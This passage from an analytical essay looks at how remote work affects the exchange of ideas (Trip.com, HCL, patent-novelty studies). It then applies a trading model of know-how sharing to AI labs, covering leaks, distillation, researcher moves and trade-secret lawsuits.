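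During the six-month trial, 4.8 per cent of the hybrid group resigned, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others. The two groups did not differ detectably in performance grades or promotions over the next two years, or in the lines of code that 653 engineers wrote during the trial. James Liang, who co-wrote the study, is Trip.com's chairman, but the company assigned people by birthday, which makes it hard to favour either group.

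The trial is good evidence that a hybrid week does not reduce what individuals produce, but there are several reasons why it could have missed a fall in the spread of ideas:

- An engineer who misses a useful conversation may write as much code as before, because he does not know what he missed.
- Resignations measure whether people like their jobs. Fewer resignations also mean that fewer people carry know-how to other firms, which may suit the employer but reduces spillovers.
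- If one colleague stays at home and another goes to the office, both miss the conversation. Comparing them cannot reveal a loss that they share.

Trip.com's reviews included a score for innovation, which did not differ between the groups. This is the closest the trial came to measuring ideas, but a manager's rating does not show where an employee's ideas came from or who else used them. In an earlier paper on the trial, *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2022) checked whether having more teammates in the hybrid group harmed a person's grades and found no sign that it did.

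The groups also differed little in how much time they spent in the office. Staff worked from home on only about 46 per cent of the days when they could, so the trial mostly compared four days in the office with five. Even so, the hybrid group sent 12.7 per cent more internal messages. Messages to close contacts rose by 20 per cent and messages to other people by 6.3 per cent, a milder version of the pattern at Microsoft.

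### Suggestions from 48,000 employees

HCL Technologies, an Indian computer services company, has an online system through which any employee can propose an idea. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024), in *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, studied its records for more than 48,000 employees. When everyone worked at home, employees submitted as many ideas as before, but the ideas were less likely to reach clients or be rated well by them.

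When the company moved to hybrid work, the number of ideas fell by 22 per cent, from about one per employee every nine years to one every twelve. The fall was larger in teams whose members differed more in how often they came into the office. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that a team can talk easily if everyone is in the office or everyone is online, but not if it is split between the two.

The whole company changed its arrangements at the same time, so there was no comparison group like the one at Trip.com. Controlling for the long-term trend makes the estimated fall about three times as large as the 22 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without the change.

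Remote staff can still learn from one another. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* reports that, at a fully remote company in Japan, people in teams with longer-serving members produced more, especially if they were new themselves. More communication did not bring a comparable gain. Perhaps experienced teammates know who can answer a question, which saves newcomers from asking everyone.

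### Inventions from densely populated places

The best evidence on exchange beyond a single firm comes from Gaetani, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?*. In American patent applications from 2011 to 2021, they counted the pairs of words that had never appeared together in an earlier patent. An application with many new pairs probably combines ideas in a new way. They looked at the novelty of the top 1 per cent and top 5 per cent of applications in each town or district.

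Before the pandemic, the most novel inventions tended to come from densely populated places. Doubling a place's density went with an estimated increase of about 154 new word pairs in a patent at the threshold for the top 1 per cent by novelty, compared with about 125 in 2020 and 2021. The advantage of dense places fell by 18.5 per cent on this measure, and by 22.9 per cent at the threshold for the top 5 per cent. The number of patents and the novelty of a typical patent did not change in this way.

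Gaetani and colleagues then used phone data to see where people had stopped going to workplaces and restaurants. Controlling for changes in home working accounted for 37 per cent of the fall at the top 1 per cent threshold, and controlling for restaurant visits about a third, but the two overlap and cannot be added. The fall was similar whether or not any of a patent's inventors lived in the same district, which suggests that inventors had lost useful contact with people outside their teams.

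Those people could have been colleagues in other departments, so the study does not isolate exchange between firms, let alone rivals. The result also depends on how one measures the fall. If the most novel inventions became 10 per cent less novel everywhere, dense places would lose more new word pairs because they started with more. When Gaetani and colleagues measured percentage changes, they found no significant difference between dense and sparse places. They think the pandemic disrupted a few exceptional projects rather than making dense places less productive in general.

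The advantage also began to shrink by June 2020, three months after the closures. That seems quick if the cause was a loss of ideas, since inventors would have needed time to develop those ideas before applying for a patent.

Gaetani and colleagues' data stop in 2021, so they did not measure whether the advantage recovered and leave that question to future research. They do call the setback temporary, and they doubt that online contact can replace cities.

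In *When Working From Home Matters*, Davison studied patenting by firms whose staff returned to the office at different rates. Davison used county-level support for Donald Trump as an instrumental variable, because offices in counties with strong support had more visits after the pandemic began. Working from home had no significant effect on patenting overall, but it reduced patenting at large firms, highly innovative firms and firms in fast-changing fields. This is consistent with Gaetani and colleagues' finding that the total number of patents held up while the most novel inventions suffered. Davison's study does not show whether the affected firms had lost conversations with outsiders or among their own staff.

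Neither study measured meetings between people from different firms. Atkin and colleagues measured these meetings before the pandemic, and estimated that citations between firms would fall by about 5 per cent if a quarter of Silicon Valley's office workers worked from home.

### Offices that are still partly empty

If informal exchange depends on people being in the same place, it should have recovered only as far as they returned to the office. By October 2024 Americans were working about 25 per cent of days at home, five times the 2019 level, according to slides by Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), also titled *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*. Office occupancy had been steady at about half its 2019 level since 2023. These figures cover all industries, not just engineering.

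In Emanuel and colleagues' badge records, which run to mid-2024, the online retailer's engineers came into the office an average of 0.6 days a week when the company encouraged two, and 1.9 when it called for three. An announced rule is therefore a poor guide to attendance, and any stricter rules technology firms have introduced since would bring engineers together only as far as they complied.

The overlap also depends on which days people choose. Suppose engineers at two neighbouring firms each come in 1.9 days a week. If they choose at random from all five days, they will both be in the area on about 0.7 days a week. If they choose only from Tuesday to Thursday, as most of the retailer's engineers did, the overlap rises to 1.2 days. Before the pandemic, the overlap would have been close to five days.

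### Messages that leave copies

Remote work should harm chance exchange more than trading between people who already know each other. Minimill engineers traded know-how by telephone, and the Trip.com staff wrote most of their extra messages to close contacts. Making new contacts is harder online. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a review of earlier research, notes that remote staff may know who has the answer but not feel confident enough to ask. Companies' organised attempts to encourage informal contact did not automatically restore it.

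Some exchange has moved into writing. Microsoft's staff sent more emails and instant messages after they left the office, and Trip.com's hybrid group also wrote more, but the online retailer's engineers exchanged fewer written comments once they no longer sat together. Written exchanges leave a record that conversations over lunch do not. Trip.com's internal system keeps the sender, recipients and hour of each message, and the online retailer could give researchers the text of 174,014 review comments.

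Trading know-how in writing carries different risks from trading it in conversation. A friend who hears a method explained over a drink has to remember it, but one who has the explanation in writing can forward it word for word to a third firm. That makes it easier to break a norm like the minimills' rule against passing information on, although a forwarded message may also show who broke it. Years later, an employer can still search for a message that an engineer sent from a company account. The employer probably cannot see messages in his private account, but a court hearing a trade-secret case might order him to produce them. Engineers who understand these risks may write less freely than they would talk, and save the most useful details for the next time they meet.

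## What the findings predict for AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, compete as directly as the minimills did, and their engineers also know people at rival firms. Much of the useful knowledge these engineers could share is algorithmic insight, meaning how to train or run a model better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts in AI and security how such knowledge might get out.

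An insight can be as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code or as small as a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the attention mechanism, the design idea behind most current language models, as an example of a small one. The experts thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They ranked leaks through people, including careless talk, as the most serious risk. These are informed opinions about what could happen, and they do not show how often engineers give insights away.

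### How the labs compare with earlier industries

The table compares the labs with three industries from earlier chapters. The entries for AI labs rest on expert opinion and news reports.

| | Steel minimills, 1980s | Cleveland ironworks, 1850–1875 | Silicon Valley electronics, 1970s–1980s | AI labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between firms | Spread across the country, with some neighbours | One district | One region | A cluster around San Francisco, with rivals in China and elsewhere |
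| Job mobility | Not measured | Consulting engineers moved from firm to firm | Over 35% staff turnover a year in the 1970s | High among well-known researchers |
| Advantage from keeping a method exclusive | Usually small | Small | Not measured | From almost nothing to a lead of many months |
| Time a rival needs to find the same thing | Usually short | Years, if it relied on its own furnaces | Not measured | Weeks to years |
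| Return favour | Likely | Likely from the district, but not from any one firm | Likely | Plausible between acquaintances, but not measured |

AI labs differ from the minimills mainly in how much an exclusive method can be worth. In von Hippel's model, sharing is profitable only if R, the rent from a method that a rival also has, exceeds ΔR, the extra rent from keeping it exclusive. For a lab, ΔR depends heavily on how soon the rival would find the method anyway.

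Suppose a training method saves a lab $10 million a month and will be obsolete in 20 months, so R is $200 million. While a rival lacks the method, the lab earns another $15 million a month from customers who prefer its better model. If the rival would find the method within three months, ΔR is $45 million, and the lab gains by exchanging it for something equally valuable. If the rival would need 18 months, ΔR is $270 million, and both labs do better by keeping their methods secret. With these invented figures, exchange stops being worthwhile when the rival would need more than a little over 13 months.

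### Ordinary fixes and exclusive methods

The minimill engineers readily shared solutions that a competent rival could have worked out for itself. If lab engineers behave similarly, one might tell a friend at a competitor why a training run keeps crashing, but not how his own lab made its newest model better than the competitor's.

The evidence that small fixes circulate among labs is anecdotal. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a newspaper report that some researchers at rival labs have shared houses in San Francisco and read new papers together for hints of the next advance. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that he often hears "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. People he knows through safety research usually tell him only what their employers would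 accept, but other people occasionally volunteer what seem to be important secrets.

That resembles the steel industry, where most engineers used judgement and a few gave away too much. But Redwood does not compete with the labs, so telling Shlegeris something harms an employer less than telling a rival. Nobody has asked lab engineers about requests they granted and refused, as Schrader asked steel managers. Engineers can now ask an AI model about many routine problems instead of asking a friend, which may have reduced this kind of trading.

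There is better evidence that labs can keep their most valuable insights exclusive, as the aerospace engineers did before a contract. The clearest case is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful solutions. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. He counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the model's release in September 2024. OpenAI had also finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

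Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its reasoning method. If so, von Hippel's model does not explain well why OpenAI's engineers didn't discuss the method. Engineers who believed that rivals knew it would have thought ΔR was close to zero and had little reason to keep it secret. Company rules or ordinary loyalty may have mattered more than any estimate of the secret's value.

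The Chinchilla scaling laws are a possible counterexample. They describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google's DeepMind published them. If somebody at DeepMind had told them, a valuable insight leaked while it was still exclusive. But they may have worked it out themselves, in which case it was not exclusive. Shlegeris does not report which happened.

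### Why rivals caught up on reasoning models

Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1 and about 14 months after November 2023, when OpenAI's project was already under way. Mansfield's manufacturers needed 12 to 18 months just to learn that a rival had decided to develop something. DeepSeek built a competing product in that time.

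Conversation between engineers is only one possible reason for this speed. Another is that a release shows rivals that an approach works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once somebody had done it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, and without a leak, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching it. Their version scored 80.3 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

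Other labs may also have been working on the same idea. Epoch AI's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic probably had related work in progress or had heard about the method earlier, since two weeks seems too short to start from nothing.

A lab can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice loosely called distillation in the industry. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for this purpose. Distillation passes on a model's capabilities without any engineer explaining how the model was built.

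Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation could let a lab reach similar performance with several times less computing power. Distillation does not need much data either. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's models. But a lab that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and also credits their engineers with real innovation.

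DeepSeek's speed suggests that a lab did not need to be near OpenAI to follow it, since its engineers probably had few chance meetings with OpenAI's staff. Conversation may still have helped nearby labs, which would be consistent with Anthropic taking a rumoured two weeks to DeepSeek's four months. But Anthropic also had far more computing power, and its two weeks may refer to an internal version, while DeepSeek's four months end with a public release. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the dates on which each lab first heard about the method from someone else, began work on it and got it running.

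### The view that labs have few lasting secrets

Shlegeris argues that labs do not have much to leak. To estimate how much insiders know, he compared a job at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know some months from now. He would be indifferent between them if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. The company staff he asked gave a similar figure on average, but he says he is unsure of it and would like to see a proper survey.

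Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months is for an outsider with many friends in the labs, so it already includes the effect of gossip. Someone without those contacts would be further behind. The estimate also measures how useful inside information is for making AI safe, not for building a better model. Shlegeris considers algorithms the least important inside information for safety, but they could be the most important for a competitor. His figure therefore doesn't estimate how long a lab can keep a method from its rivals.

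Shlegeris bases his view partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. He adds that their developers probably trained them partly on the closed models' answers, so the gap in methods may be larger than the gap in performance.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made nearly the opposite forecast. Because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, Aschenbrenner expected that, unless their secrets leaked, a few American companies would pull far ahead of open models, with an advantage equivalent to at least ten times as much computing power. He also thought secrets were already leaking, and wrote that a spy could learn them by going to "any SF party".

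Open models have stayed close to proprietary ones, which fits both Shlegeris's view that the labs had little to hide and Aschenbrenner's claim that their secrets leaked. Distillation alone could also explain it, so we can't tell from the size of the gap who is right. If Shlegeris is right, ΔR is small for most of what lab engineers know, and their conversations do their employers little harm and have little effect on which lab leads.

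### Strong labs near one another

Steel managers preferred to help people who knew a lot, and the Silicon Valley phone study linked meetings between firms to more patent citations. These findings suggest that exchange should be greatest between capable labs in the same region. The Epoch AI essay suggests, without measuring the effect, that local spillovers probably help the well-funded labs around San Francisco more than other AI companies. The labs also have other ties that could carry know-how. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Axios describes them as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" in which companies invest in one another, use the same cloud providers and hire from the same small group of researchers.

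If these labs traded know-how heavily with each other, they should share knowledge that outsiders lack. Shlegeris thinks there has been relatively little such knowledge, since most of the secrets he knows of were each held by only one company. That is modest evidence against heavy trading. But he hears the gossip too, and may not count shared knowledge as secret if it had already reached him.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. If a lab that spends $1 billion on training finds a way to cut that cost by a fifth, it saves $200 million, but a lab that spends $10 billion could save $2 billion with the same method. Von Hippel's assumption that both sides exchange things of equal value therefore fits trades between two large labs better than trades between a large lab and a small one.

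Even generous exchange of know-how would not make up for a large difference in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose one lab has 10 units of computing power and another has 1, and the larger lab discovers how to get twice as much from each unit. Its advantage grows from tenfold to twentyfold. If the method leaks, the smaller lab doubles its output too, and the advantage returns to tenfold.

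Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a ten-month lead in methods has roughly the same effect as 2.4 times as much computing power. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need methods roughly 27 months ahead to make up the difference. The rate is an average, and Epoch AI allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could matter much more.

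Epoch AI gives other reasons to doubt that spillovers close the gap. Larger labs also learn from smaller ones, especially those that publish their models. A lab that learns a rival's method must still train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival keeps improving its own. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy what works.

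### Researchers who change labs

Engineers who changed jobs in Silicon Valley brought their new employers know-how that they could not fully explain over the telephone, and the same should be true of AI researchers. Toner says that secrets often move between companies, and between countries, "inside the heads of researchers". California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements makes it easy for researchers at the labs around San Francisco to change employers.

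Several prominent researchers changed labs in 2026. The Information reported in June that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI. According to Axios, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic at about the same time. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Meta recruited leading researchers at great expense, but several left soon afterwards.

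These moves show that people with valuable knowledge often change employers, but not that their new employers adopted anything they brought. A researcher would have to compare a lab's methods before and after it hired someone to show that, and the labs do not publish enough to make the comparison. A study of hiring across many firms may be more practical. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves of AI staff between firms to test whether a firm's place in this network predicts its later performance better than the size of its AI staff does.

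A researcher may also give a rival information without joining it, because employers ask candidates about their previous work. Someone who interviews at three labs and joins one might leave useful information at all three. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that an engineer OpenAI had recruited gave a presentation about his work during his interviews, and that his slides described xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best and what had gone wrong.

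On 15 June 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). She called questions about past work "a routine part of the hiring process" and found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. She also held that passively receiving a secret, even knowingly, would not be misappropriation under the federal law. The ruling did not settle whether the engineer had revealed any secrets. It suggests that a lab can hear a good deal in an interview with little legal risk, provided it does not ask for secrets or use anything it should know is a secret.

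The other prominent case began in July 2026, when Apple (2026) sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen its trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit. According to Fortune (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief used confidential Apple codenames in recruiting and asked candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. OpenAI denies the claims. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of a rival's staff is legal in California, but that using documents they had taken would be a problem.

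In October the defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect devices and accounts that held any. The agreement did not decide whether anyone had taken secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 27 November OpenAI accused Apple of stealing its secrets. OpenAI says that Apple rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and learned OpenAI's hardware plans from him, which Apple denies.

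OpenAI also says that Apple's case depends on unauthorised monitoring of a former employee's personal messages. Whether or not the court agrees, engineers who follow the case have another reason to discuss sensitive matters in person.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the Apple dispute is not mainly about developing AI models, so it provides little evidence about algorithmic insight. Lawsuits are also a biased sample of job moves. A company can look for copied files and missing parts, but it can hardly prove that a former employee remembers which experiments failed. Court cases will therefore make deliberate copying look more important, and ordinary experience less important, than they are.

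### When staff expect the race to end soon

An engineer who shares know-how today expects a favour later. In von Hippel's example, with R at 10 and ΔR at 4, trading is worthwhile only if the next exchange has a weight of at least 0.4. Suppose two researchers at different labs help each other about once a year. If each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one lab will have pulled decisively ahead within the year, the weight is about 0.8 and trading is still worthwhile. At 70 per cent, the weight falls to 0.3 and it no longer is. ΔR may also rise as the end approaches, as it seems to have done for aerospace engineers before a contract.

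Shlegeris thinks gossip "might dry up" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. A company confident of its lead would also have less reason to release its newest models, so outsiders would learn less from those too.

This is still a forecast, and nobody has measured whether exchange between labs has fallen. People at the 2025 gathering beside NeurIPS complained that the leading labs were less open, but they may have meant publication, which companies control, rather than private conversation.

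Job moves might increase even as conversation declines. Axios reports that some researchers think their expertise will command a high price for only a limited time, because AI systems may eventually do more of their work. Researchers who believe this have less reason to build up favours and more reason to sell what they know now by changing employers. Since a move transfers more know-how than a conversation, total leakage between labs could grow late in a race. The moves of 2026 are consistent with this, but very high pay would also explain them.

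### What a lab loses by sealing itself

Quanex refused to trade know-how and believed it had nothing to learn from rivals, while engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation lost contact with colleagues who had left. A lab that forbids outside conversation should likewise learn less, by an amount that depends on its position.

In the earlier example of a ban on a gatekeeper's outside contacts, the firm avoided losing 40 but gave up know-how worth 100. A lab so far ahead that its rivals' insights are worth nothing to it would save the same 40 and give up nothing. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for a clear leader, though it would also seem sensible to a lab that wrongly believes it is one.

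The RAND study describes five levels of security for algorithmic insights. The lowest two are largely good practices that many companies already follow. The highest two, meant to stop capable foreign intelligence services, could require isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to fundamentally change how a lab works. At each level above the first, a lab divides its knowledge further, so fewer people know all of it. This limits what one careless engineer can reveal, but also what a gatekeeper can pass on to colleagues who need the knowledge.

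Aschenbrenner argues that strict secrecy is practical, citing quantitative trading firms. People at these firms told him they could give away their company's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. This shows that companies can keep secrets that would be easy to tell, but not that an AI lab would gain by doing so. A trading strategy loses nearly all its value when a competitor uses it, so R is close to zero and the firms have nothing to gain by exchanging it. A training method still saves a lab money after a rival has learned it.

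No study has compared the progress of more and less secretive labs. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the labs with the most valuable insights have the most reason to hide them.

### Harm to people outside the exchange

Von Hippel's model includes only the gains and losses of the two firms. That simplification was reasonable for steel, where customers also benefited from cheaper production and an engineer's advice about a caster could have harmed few other people. An exchange between AI labs could benefit both companies and still harm everyone else, if the shared know-how reaches a hostile state or speeds the development of dangerous capabilities.

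If R is 10 and ΔR is 4, each lab gains 6 from an exchange and the two together gain 12. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the insight will reach a government that uses it to cause harm worth 2,000. The expected harm is 20, so the exchange does more harm than good. The labs would still make the exchange, because other people bear the harm.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He feared that a rival state would then race ahead without safety precautions, and that the United States would lose the lead it needed to take precautions itself. Chinese labs have remained competitive, but Toner's explanations include their own innovation as well as several kinds of theft. The public record does not show how much these labs learned from conversations with American engineers.

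The need for computing power limits what some recipients can do with an insight, but it is not a complete safeguard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who cannot use an insight might sell it to a better-equipped group. They also warn that techniques for improving a model after its main training often need little computing power, so a small team could apply them to a downloaded model.

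They take no position on which insights labs should protect, and describe the wider spread of general improvements as "highly contested". An insight that makes AI cheaper might help hospitals as well as weapons programmes. Shlegeris would like outsiders to know more about how companies train their models to behave safely and deal with problems that arise, which he considers the most important information insiders have. If a lab explained to a rival how it had corrected a dangerous fault, the public could gain more than either company, in which case the labs would have too little reason to share it. A ban on all technical conversation with competitors would also stop this exchange.
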